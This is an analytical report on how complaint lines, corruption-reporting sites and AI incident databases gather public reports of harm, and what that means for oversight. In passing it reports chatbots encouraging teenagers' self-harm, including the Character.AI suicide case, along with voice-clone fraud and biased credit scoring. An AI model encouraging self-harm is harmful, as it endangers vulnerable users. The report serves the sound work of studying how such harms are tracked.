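# Can public reports of AI harm guide oversight? Evidence from complaint lines, corruption-reporting sites and AI incident databases

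## What public reporting is and what overseers need from it

Public reporting of harm means that ordinary people tell an authority or a company that something has gone wrong, or submit an account of it to a public database. People have long reported potholes, bribe demands, faulty products and the side effects of medicines this way. They now also report harm from artificial intelligence, and the officials who oversee AI systems have to decide how much to rely on these reports.

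A letter from Senator Markey's office to the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes an Ohio driver whose Tesla, running the company's Full Self-Driving software, drove through a railway crossing arm and skidded off the road near an oncoming train. The event at the crossing is an incident. The driver's account of it becomes a report once the driver submits it to a channel that collects such accounts. An incident may have many reports or none. The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that produce a report. For example, if the software misreads a hundred crossings and four drivers tell the agency, the rate is 4 per cent. Exposure is the number of times the harm could have occurred, which here is the number of times a car approached a crossing with the software driving.

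Verification means checking that the event happened and that an AI system was involved. Video can confirm that a car crashed but may not show whether the software or the driver was steering. Uptake is an action by an authority or company that someone can trace to reports, such as an inspection, a recall or a new rule. The senator asks for uptake in the letter. An investigation that the agency opened because of drivers' complaints would be an example.

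### The channels

New York City's 311 line takes complaints about noise, heating and broken streets and passes them to the responsible department. I Paid a Bribe, a website that the Indian non-profit Janaagraha started in 2010, publishes people's accounts of officials asking them for bribes. The road-safety agency's complaint form is a product-safety channel. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, a medical side-effect register, collects suspected reactions to medicines from doctors and patients, who don't have to show that the drug was the cause before reporting.

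AI has two further kinds of reporting channel. An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. The best-known one is the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles. A user-report channel covers a single AI system. For example, the thumbs-down button under a ChatGPT answer sends users' feedback to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

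Public reporting channels differ most in who receives the reports. A 311 complaint about a pothole goes to a department with a repair crew, while an entry in the AI Incident Database reaches whoever reads it. A report can lead to action only if it has enough detail and goes to a body with enough power to act on it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and describes them along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and who receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The policy goal belongs first because a channel that serves one goal well can be useless for another.

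### Why company monitoring is not enough

A company that runs an AI service already monitors it with software that raises an alarm when requests fail or slow down. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much this software misses. In Microsoft's incident records for its generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. The share was 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services.

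*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) rightly cites the 38.3 per cent as a sign of gaps in automated coverage, but it is much weaker evidence about the public. The people in question were "engineers and customers", with no split between the two, so Microsoft's own staff may account for most of the figure. The incidents were also not mainly harms to people. Among the severe incidents that the team read closely, 49.8 per cent were degraded performance and 35.7 per cent were failed deployments. Only 14.5 per cent were invalid outputs, which included poor answers and mistakes by content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

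Still, that small group is the one closest to harm, and Chen and colleagues note that users often caught it. This makes sense because a monitor that counts errors and delays would not flag a server that promptly returns a harmful answer. False alarms made up 6.6 per cent of the human reports, compared with 11.0 per cent of the monitors' alerts. But the human reports took longer to deal with. Engineers had to pass 14.3 per cent of them to a different team, compared with about 9 per cent of the monitors' alerts, partly because automatic tickets have the failing service's name in the title.

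The records end in early 2024, when nearly half of these services were still in development or preview, so the human share may well have fallen since. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers now use classifiers to screen inputs and outputs in real time, run slower checks on whatever the classifiers flag, and periodically review the logs. Their stronger argument for public reports, which does not depend on the 38.3 per cent, is that some harms are diffuse and happen where neither the provider nor the organisation using the system can see them, so only the people affected can detect them. For example, if a family loses a flat because of a tenant-screening score, the system's log shows only the score.

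### Two definitions of an AI incident

Databases use different definitions of what they collect. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. A system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. The definition includes "alleged" because the database records public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

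The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a rival catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out, asks for actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- injury or damage to someone's health, including mental health
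- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", and Perset and Aranda put near misses there explicitly.

The two definitions treat a phone call from July 2024 differently. Someone using a cloned voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, called another executive at the company about a secret deal. The executive noticed slightly mechanical intonations and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call ended there and the fraud failed (Fortune, 2024). Under the first definition this is an incident, and the AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 966*. The database's editors count an event as a near harm if the system helped start a chain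 of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. Here the executive's question broke it. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down would usually not qualify, because the safeguard is part of the system.

The Ferrari call is a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the OECD's monitor labels it an incident. A language model assigns the labels. The OECD's *Ferrari Executive Thwarts Deepfake Scam Attempt* (2024) includes the model's explanation that the cloned voice caused or facilitated "attempted harm". The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Targets Bharti Executive* (2024) uses the same phrase for another transfer that the target stopped in time. The monitor's incident total therefore includes some harms that were attempted but did not happen, and should not be read as a count of realised harm.

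### Six filters between a harm and a database

Public databases of AI harms miss far more harms than they include by mistake. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

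Somebody first has to notice that a lender is refusing unusually many people in certain postcodes (detection), then trace the refusals to the lender's model rather than to a strict branch manager (attribution). A record, such as the refusal letters or the scores themselves, has to exist and survive (recording). It has to reach a person who will report it (disclosure). The database has to pick up that report, which is less likely if the only article about it is in a language that few contributors read (capture). Finally, the event has to fit the database's definition (scope). A statistical study of the postcodes that identified no specific event would go into the AI Incident Database as an "issue", its term for a hazard or concern not yet tied to a qualifying event. Mengesha and colleagues expect a case like this to fail early, with no claimant able to afford to pursue it, no journalist covering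 it, and the lender eventually replacing the model before anyone names the pattern.

The losses compound because each pass rate in this table applies to the events that got through the filter above it. The rates are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Filter | Invented pass rate | Events left out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 40% | 200 |
| Recording | 50% | 100 |
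| Disclosure | 20% | 20 |
| Capture | 50% | 10 |
| Scope | 80% | 8 |

Of the thousand events, twenty produce a report, so the reporting rate is 2 per cent. Eight of the thousand, or 0.8 per cent, reach the database. Even if the editors found and included every report, the database would have only twenty entries and would miss the other 980 events.

Multiplying the pass rates also exaggerates differences between kinds of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a US chatbot's shocking answers pass the same six filters at 90, 80, 80, 60, 70 and 90 per cent. About 22 per cent of those events would reach the database. Their pass rate at each filter is at most three times that of the events in the table, yet they are 27 times as likely to appear. The difference between the two totals would therefore mostly reflect the filters and be a poor guide to which harm is more common.

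### Four uses, four standards

How much this matters depends on whether the overseer wants to use the reports to notice a new problem, direct inspections, measure a trend or prove a case.

Noticing a new problem requires the least from public reports. A few true reports are enough, and false alarms are tolerable as long as staff have time to check them. Even the channel in the table, which misses most events, would be enough to detect a widespread harm. If each event has a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching the database, independently of the others, a hundred events give a 55 per cent chance of at least one entry, and a thousand make an entry all but certain. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If applicants never learn that a model scored them, attribution fails every time, and no number of refusals will produce a report.

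To decide what to inspect, officials have to compare places, firms or products, and complaint counts are an unreliable basis for comparison if reporting rates differ. Suppose one district files 100 complaints and another files 50. If residents of the first report one harm in ten and residents of the second report one in fifty, the true figures are 1,000 and 2,500 harms, and inspectors who follow the complaints will go to the wrong district first. Officials therefore need comparable reporting rates or a way to correct for the difference. Low rates don't distort the ranking if they are equally low everywhere and exposure is similar.

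A trend needs more again. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes together the tendency to report, the scale of exposure and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. If each reported event yields one report, the relation is:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

An overseer who wants to know whether a system is becoming more dangerous needs to track harm per use. Reports can show this trend if the share of harms that people report stays the same and someone knows or can estimate how much the system is used. Even a biased source can show the trend if its bias is stable, because the reporting rate cancels out when two years are compared. For example, if reports double while use triples and the reporting rate holds steady, harm per use has fallen by a third, although total harm has doubled. If a burst of press coverage made people readier to report in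 the second year, the same figures don't support either conclusion.

Proving a case doesn't require knowing how common the harm is, and one report can be enough if the evidence behind it survives. Sidhu and colleagues list what an investigator would want: how the user interacted with the system, what actions any AI agent took, which instructions or permissions had changed, and the organisation's records of later modifications, safeguards and approvals. The company holds most of this evidence, and the person harmed has little of it. The company's records have gaps too, since an organisation that deploys someone else's model may be unable to monitor everything its users put into it. Logging more would close some of those gaps but would reduce privacy for every user, including the great majority who will never report anything.

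## Who reports harm and who stays silent

To report a harm, people have to know what happened, what caused it and where to report it. They also have to expect the report to achieve something and think the result worth the effort and any risk. A driver who hits a pothole knows what happened and what caused it, but may not meet the other conditions. Many people who suffer a harm fail to meet at least one condition, and which one depends on the harm and on who they are.

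Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, write the last part of the decision as a formula, which they adapt from a classic account of why people vote:

R = P × B − C

A person reports if P × B is greater than C, where P is the probability that the report makes a difference, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the time and effort of reporting. Suppose a driver would pay £10 to have a pothole filled. If the driver thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a repair, a report is worth £4, which probably justifies spending a few minutes on an online form. If the chance is 2 per cent, a report is worth 20p, which probably doesn't. C would also include fear of retaliation. The formula applies only to people who already know that something went wrong and where to report it.

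### Most fraud victims never tell the government

Fraud is useful for studying silent victims because surveys can find people who never complained. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses three surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45 per cent of cases, the victim complained to someone other than family and friends. Thirty per cent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12 per cent to a bank, card company or other payment service. Less than 3 per cent complained to any government body. Including the Better Business Bureaus, private organisations that take complaints about companies, brings the figure to 4.8 per cent.

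This is roughly what the formula predicts, because a seller or a bank can give the money back, while a complaint to a federal agency mostly helps other people. An agency that relies on public complaints therefore hears from very few victims.

Whether victims complained also depended heavily on the kind of fraud. Of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61 per cent complained to somebody, compared with under 20 per cent of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. The most likely explanation is that an unexpected charge is easy to spot, whereas someone who paid for a pointless repair has a working computer afterwards and may never learn that nothing was wrong with it. Embarrassment could produce the same figures, however. Around 20 per cent of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1 per cent of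 people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. If the two frauds had equal numbers of victims, debt-relief fraud would look at least twenty times as common in those complaints.

A 2026 poll found more reporting to the authorities than Anderson's surveys did. According to AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 28 per cent of Americans who said they had been scammed told local or state authorities and 15 per cent told federal law enforcement. This doesn't show that reporting has risen, because the poll covered all kinds of scam and asked only people who described themselves as scam victims, which leaves out anyone who never noticed the scam. But the order of preference was much the same, with 58 per cent going to their bank or card company.

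### Does a successful first report lead to a second?

FixMyStreet, a website that the British charity mySociety launched in 2007, lets people report potholes, broken streetlights and graffiti by clicking on a map. It sends each report to the local council and publishes it. Sjoberg and colleagues analysed 399,364 reports from 154,957 users to see whether people were more likely to report again if the first problem they reported was fixed.

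Among users whose first problem was marked as fixed, 24.1 per cent sent another report, compared with 13.6 per cent of other users. But in about 80 per cent of cases, the person who reported the problem also marked it as fixed. People who return to the site to do that are already keen users, and would be more likely to report again anyway.

The researchers therefore dropped everyone who had marked their own first report as fixed. Among the remaining users, they compared those whose problem the council or another user had marked as fixed within 35 days with those whose problem had no such mark. They also left out councils where nobody had yet marked another person's problem as fixed. They counted a later report only if it arrived between 35 days and a year after the first, so that the fix always came before the later report.

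This left 78,626 users, of whom 3,655 had their problem fixed. After adjusting for the date, the council, the type of problem and whether the user had attached a photo, the researchers estimated that 11.6 per cent of users would report again without a fix and 18.2 per cent with one, a relative increase of 57 per cent.

The study was not an experiment, and Sjoberg and colleagues do not claim that the effect is causal. People who write clear reports may get more repairs and may also be more eager to report in the first place, and a photo is only a rough sign of clarity or eagerness. Nobody checked the streets, so a problem counted as "fixed" if someone said it was. Even among users whose problem was fixed, more than 80 per cent did not report again within the year, although some may have had nothing to report. Most users filed only one report, but one filed 2,108, which mySociety attributed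 to diligence.

### Keeping reporters going in Kampala

Researchers can deal with the problem of keen users by randomly choosing who gets a response. *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* (Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs, 2019) describes two experiments run with the city authority of Kampala, Uganda's capital. The authority wanted to know where contractors were failing to collect rubbish. Residents signed up as reporters and answered questions by free text message.

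The first experiment, which began in November 2015, had 1,034 reporters and tested whether neighbours could pick better reporters than recruiters could find on the street. In some randomly chosen zones of the city, recruiters signed up adults they met on the street. In the other zones, they asked residents to nominate someone trustworthy. Over seven weeks and seventeen prompts, nominated reporters averaged 0.52 valid reports each and street recruits averaged 0.43, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

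The second experiment, in the summer of 2016, had 2,866 reporters, including 1,021 from the first. It tested nomination by the local council chair, a promise that the chair would announce reporters' names at a community meeting, and a response from the city. In zones with a response, reporters received two to five extra messages a week telling them the authority was using their reports to plan its work. They also got a phone call, and the authority drew up and carried out plans for their zone. Reporters elsewhere heard nothing back, and the authority received their reports only after the eight weeks ended.

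Neither nomination nor public recognition had a detectable effect, but the response added about 0.36 reports per person over fifteen prompts. Most of this increase came from people who had joined in the first experiment. The response raised the share of them who sent at least one valid report by 9.2 percentage points, from 17.5 per cent, and raised their total number of reports by 79 per cent. Among new recruits, the share rose by only 4.4 points, from 34.4 per cent, and the total number of reports did not clearly change.

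Buntaine and colleagues attribute the difference to learning, arguing that people start with some belief about whether the city will act and revise it as the weeks pass. This explanation fits the results and the low activity of the earlier recruits who got no response. But people were not randomly assigned to join early or late. The two groups came from different zones and may have differed in other ways.

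The response brought in more messages that staff had to clean up or throw away. When the researchers surveyed people five weeks later, they found no detectable effect on trust in government or on willingness to help with another reporting scheme. Because reporters got both messages and cleaner streets, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Everyone also received regular prompts and could win about $10 of phone credit in a weekly lottery, so the results are better evidence about how to keep people reporting than about how to get a stranger to make a first complaint.

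### Who uses city complaint lines

Complaint lines usually record who called but not who had something to complain about. In *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2020) could compare complaints to 311, the non-emergency line in Kansas City, Missouri, with the city's own inspection scores for 29,884 stretches of street. They divided the city into 500-metre squares and calculated how many street complaints to expect from each, based on the condition of the streets, their length and the number of properties. They then compared these figures with the actual complaints from 2014 to 2017. Residents complained less than expected in 407 squares and more than expected in 583.

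| | Fewer complaints than expected | More complaints than expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| Households in poverty | 25.8% | 7.9% |
| White residents | 33.7% | 80.3% |
| Black residents | 54.7% | 10.8% |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance (out of 5) | 2.15 | 2.91 |

The streets in the squares with fewer complaints scored at least 20 points lower on a 100-point scale. Residents there were also less satisfied with street maintenance, so contentment doesn't explain why they complained so little.

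Kontokosta and Hong argue that people in poorer areas save their calls for more serious problems. Street complaints made up a larger share of the total in richer areas, while complaints about building conditions made up a larger share in poorer ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if an area complains less about streets, everything else automatically becomes a larger share of its total. The calculation of expected complaints is also questionable. It multiplies street length by the number of properties, so a square with twice as much of both is expected to produce four times as many complaints. This could overstate under-reporting in densely built districts.

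The general direction is probably right, though. Kontokosta and Hong cite a New York study in which poorer, older, Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to report street problems. They also cite Boston research in which reporting rose with neighbourhood advertising, which suggests that some people stay silent because they don't know about the reporting line. Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* likewise found substantial differences between consumers who complain and those who don't. Lenders, debt collection and cars accounted for a larger share of complaints in heavily Black areas, so if people there stay silent, officials will hear less about those problems especially.

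Websites for reporting bribes have a similar gap. The Engine Room's *New Technologies Against Petty Corruption*, which draws on conversations with people who ran such projects in 2012, notes that I Paid a Bribe had gathered 22,480 reports in two years, but that these probably came disproportionately from people comfortable with technology. Bribe Market was a Romanian site where people compared the bribes that different hospitals or offices demanded. It could realistically reach only educated people who were at ease online, but the people who would benefit most were poor. Its organisers also avoided campaigning because they feared that Romanians would not take part in anything that looked political. I Paid a Bribe had lowered the risk to reporters by keeping them anonymous, but this made it hard to find out whether the site was reaching anyone new.

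### The AI Incident Database hears mostly from observers

By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of them, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors made the other 934. The named contributors therefore made 84 per cent of all submissions, an average of about 40 each.

Contributors who submit forty reports are unlikely to have suffered all those harms themselves. Their correspondence with the database indicates that most of them come across a news article about an incident and pass it on. Some also set up keyword alerts or search for cases, and a few use language models and Google Translate to find stories in other languages. Their reports therefore depend on a journalist having already found the victim. Some anonymous submissions may come from victims, but anonymous submissions make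 up only 16 per cent of the total.

The formula helps explain why so few victims submit reports. A contributor who cares about AI safety benefits from every entry because they want a fuller public record. A person who has lost money or a job wants it back, which the database can't provide, so their P × B is close to zero however simple the form is.

A small group of observers can be a useful source because they know what the database accepts and can find cases that the victims would never have submitted. But these observers, and the journalists they read, decide which harms appear. A hundred more contributors of the same kind would find more news stories but add few harms that the press had missed.

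### How many people say they have met AI harm

Surveys suggest that contact with AI harm is common. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports on a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. The survey asked about four kinds of online harm that AI may have generated: financial fraud, deepfake images or videos, false information, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate. It found that 67 per cent of people had encountered such harm a few times, and 39 per cent many times. False information was the most common at 61 per cent, followed by financial fraud and deepfakes at 58 per cent each.

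These answers can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, because the survey is better evidence of exposure to suspicious content than of how many people AI has harmed. Seeing a deepfake of a politician counts as an encounter, but most people would not call themselves its victim, and thousands may see the same clip. For each of the four harms, at least 20 per cent of people were also unsure whether AI had generated what they saw.

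Newer figures have a similar weakness. In a survey by Malwarebytes (2026), a company that sells security software, 50 per cent of people said they had encountered an AI-driven scam, and one in ten said that someone had generated explicit images of them without their consent. *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and that 85 per cent of them could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content. If so, many of those who reported an AI scam were guessing that AI was involved. Malwarebytes also has a commercial interest in people worrying about scams, so the 50 per cent figure is best treated as a rough indication.

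Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of US adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although the question changed slightly between the two surveys. This growth means more people could witness a chatbot's mistakes, but it doesn't help anyone notice mistakes made by AI systems that people never see.

### Harms the victim cannot see

In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 93 per cent of respondents had heard of driverless cars and 90 per cent of facial recognition in policing. Only 24 per cent had heard of AI that assesses whether someone is likely to repay a loan, and 18 per cent of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, though both were already in use. Even people who have heard of such a system may not know when one has assessed them.

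When a bank uses AI to turn down a loan application, the applicant sees the refusal but not how the bank reached it. Any complaint will probably be about the bank. It may reach a financial regulator, but nobody looking for reports of AI harm will recognise it as one. Similarly, someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending money to a "relative" may report a fraud and never learn that software produced the voice.

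Victims of other harms may not know that they were harmed, or what caused it. A person whose face someone has put into an explicit video may not know that the video exists. A jobseeker may not know that an advertising system failed to show them a vacancy. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and gets worse may blame the illness. Some people who know what happened will still not report it. Mengesha and colleagues class chatbot conversations about self-harm among the harms that are too diffuse, private or personal for individual reporting, and recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

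For decisions about loans and benefits, an obvious remedy is a notice telling people that an automated system helped make the decision, the main reasons for it, and where to challenge it. Without the reasons, most people would know that a computer was involved but not whether it had made a mistake.

Survey figures give a rough sense of what notice might achieve. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and only the 24 per cent who have heard of such models suspect that one was used. If 3 per cent of those who suspect it complain to a government body, which is about the upper limit of Anderson's figure for fraud victims, the government would receive about seven complaints that mention AI. If every applicant received a notice and the complaint rate stayed at 3 per cent, it would receive thirty, and 970 people would still not complain. That rate could also rise if the notice made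 complaining easier or people trusted it to get a result.

People seem to want this information. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 61 per cent said that information on how AI systems had made decisions about them would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65 per cent said the same of a procedure for appeals. People who want an appeals procedure may not use it, however, and Kansas City's experience suggests that richer applicants might use it more. Notifying people would also prompt complaints from those whom the model had correctly refused, so somebody would have to separate these from complaints about actual mistakes.

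Even a full explanation covers only one decision. An applicant may learn from a letter that a short credit history lowered their score, and find that the history is accurate. But no single applicant can tell from the letter whether the model treats people from one postcode worse than equally reliable borrowers from another.

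## How AI incident databases gather and edit reports

Few people harmed by AI report it to a public database, so the databases collect events that are already public, mostly through the news. Volunteers find articles for the AI Incident Database and editors sort them, while software does both jobs for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The two methods produce very different totals from largely the same news.

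### From a news article to an incident record

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, traces its origins to late 2018 and to the example of aviation, which became safer by keeping records of its accidents. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant found the first entries by searching Google with terms taken from links that two researchers had assembled. The assistant read the promising results on the first three pages and left out hypothetical cases. From the start, therefore, the database held "public incidents", meaning those the popular or research press had covered.

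Anyone can now submit a source through a form that asks for its web address, title, author, dates and full text. Atherton and McGregor's guide describes how an editor then handles it in two passes. In the first, the editor stores the source as a report, which here means any source document, including a news article. The editor checks the text against the original and removes adverts and menus without changing the wording. In the second pass, the editor creates or updates the incident record that the source supports. The guide's rule is that "a report is evidence", while the incident record is the editors' own short account of the event.

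*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One article's headline said that 54 workers had needed treatment, and another's said that 24 had gone to hospital. The database groups both articles under a single incident record, and the record's description mentions only the 24.

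Before creating a record, an editor checks that at least one source describes a specific event that meets the database's definition of an incident. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it. A service outage that caused only inconvenience usually doesn't either, even if thousands of users complained.

The guide also ranks sources, putting official documents such as court filings first, then independent journalism, then specialist or local sources with unique facts. First-hand social media posts come fourth, for use when they are the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate them. This order makes sense for accuracy, but it gives victims' own accounts a small role in the database.

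Editors add later sources to the existing record if they concern the same event. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, editors add the regulator's notice to the original record. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm is a "variant". If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors can revise the record or remove it.

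Classification is the least complete part of the work. One scheme records the type of harm, and another records the likely technical cause and whether that cause is known or only suspected. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, of which 214 were classified under the first scheme and 188 under the second. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) also found the classifications patchy, although the basic fields were reliably complete.

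These gaps make the database hard to search by topic. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for incidents that affected workers but found no filter for them. Ledford had to download all 721 incidents, search them for seven terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", and read the 126 that matched. Only 57 of these were about harm or risk to people at work.

### A small team on a tight budget

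The database's 123 named contributors find most of its sources, but a much smaller group does the editing and programming. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues thanked seven people for helping develop the work on incidents and classification, and four engineers for building the software. Paeth and the four co-authors all had posts at other organisations.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, pays for this through donations and institutional support, and is now looking for sponsors. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, describes a tight budget and a jump in hosting costs in December 2025, when traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. In response, the Collaborative is running a one-year trial of sponsorship by AI safety and compliance organisations, led by Trustible, a company in that business. Sponsors get early access to the data and direct input into the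 database's development. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because companies that help others manage AI risk gain customers when AI incidents look common. However, the benefits McGregor lists don't include any say over individual entries.

McGregor had expected companies and governments to contribute incidents too, but after eight years they mostly have not, so the database still depends on the press. Companies understand their own failures best, but a candid written account of a harm can be used against them in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome, so company lawyers have good reason to be cautious.

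### Linking reports automatically

Editors match each new report to an existing incident by hand, and Russo and colleagues tested whether software could help. Their program converts the title and text of the report, and of every incident in the database, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks the incidents by how closely their numbers match the report's.

The team used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from October 2024 and held back 475 items for testing. The best model's top three suggestions included the right incident 98.2 per cent of the time. With titles alone, this fell to 77.2 per cent. A standard keyword method scored 58.4 per cent.

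An editor could therefore pick from a shortlist of three instead of searching hundreds of incidents. But the test didn't cover the harder decision of whether a report describes a new event, because every report in it already belonged to an incident in the database. The program always suggests an existing incident, even when none fits. With 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, about one report in five must have been the first for its incident, and the right answer for those would have been "none of these". Russo and colleagues also didn't try the program in the editors' daily work.

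### How the OECD's monitor sorts the news

The OECD has automated this decision along with the rest of the process. Its monitor, which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports, uses Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process has five steps:

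1. The monitor retrieves clusters with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models label the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles look like hazards, the whole event becomes a hazard.
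4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked news outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD says in one place that this process produces about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it produces an average of 30. The OECD doesn't independently check the articles' accuracy. As of September 2025 it was using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. It was also developing a form for direct submissions, which could add events that never reached the news.

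The process runs daily and covers events from the previous one to four days, when most coverage appears. The OECD acknowledges that an article published later is likely to be listed as a separate event. Step five should catch some of these duplicates, but many remain.

### Two related catalogues

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also collects public reports of AI failures. As its name suggests, its scope is somewhat wider. In one of its cases, from 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

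The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds a risk category and severity scores for ten kinds of harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, a language model assigns the category and scores, with a short explanation for each, as well as a risk level under the EU's AI Act. This fills many of the gaps that human editors leave. But any bias in the database's coverage carries over to the tracker, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

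### Why the totals differ

This table combines figures from Ledford, Russo and colleagues, Krawczyk and colleagues, and Mengesha and colleagues.

| Catalogue | Date | Incidents | Other contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | August 2024 | 721 | 3,545 reports |
| AI Incident Database | October 2024 | 815 | 3,805 reports |
| AI Incident Database | March 2026 | 1,366 | 5,499 reports |
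| AI Incident Database | Spring 2026 | 1,460 | |
| OECD monitor | Spring 2026 | 9,218 | 5,312 hazards |

In spring 2026 the OECD's monitor had more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, partly because software that scans the world's news every day finds events that volunteers never come across. But the monitor also has many more duplicates, and the models have labelled many more general articles about a trend or a danger as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues attribute both problems to the way the monitor gathers its material.

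The OECD's stricter definition of an incident should narrow the gap slightly, but its models don't always apply that definition, as the failed phone scam at Ferrari showed.

### One death in two databases

A fourteen-year-old boy spent months in a close relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers, and then died by suicide. News outlets covered the case in 2024. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health.

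When a death leads to a lawsuit or settlement, the AI Incident Database treats the death as the event and articles about the lawsuit or settlement as further reports on it. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. In the OECD's monitor, coverage of the death, the lawsuit and the settlement falls into different four-day windows, so each can become a new incident.

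Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases from 2024 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries, each about one person's suicide. The OECD's monitor had eight, but removing duplicates and general articles left only one suicide, probably this boy's. For 2025, filtering reduced the monitor's 77 matches to three cases.

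The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025. Six were about individual people, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three were general accounts of the problem. The current guide would normally class a safety test as an "issue", so human editing is imperfect too. Still, this smaller database had twice as many individual cases as the OECD's in both years. The researchers had filtered the OECD's entries by country, type of system and type of harm before searching them, which may have removed some real cases. Deaths that lead to lawsuits also stay in the news for months, so duplication is probably worse for them than for most incidents.

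### Events without clear boundaries

Some events are hard to count, however carefully an editor works. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm became part of the process. The harm had no clear end either, since some families lost children to foster care and many faced severe financial burdens. The AI Incident Database records the whole scandal as one incident, though an editor could reasonably have created one for each family.

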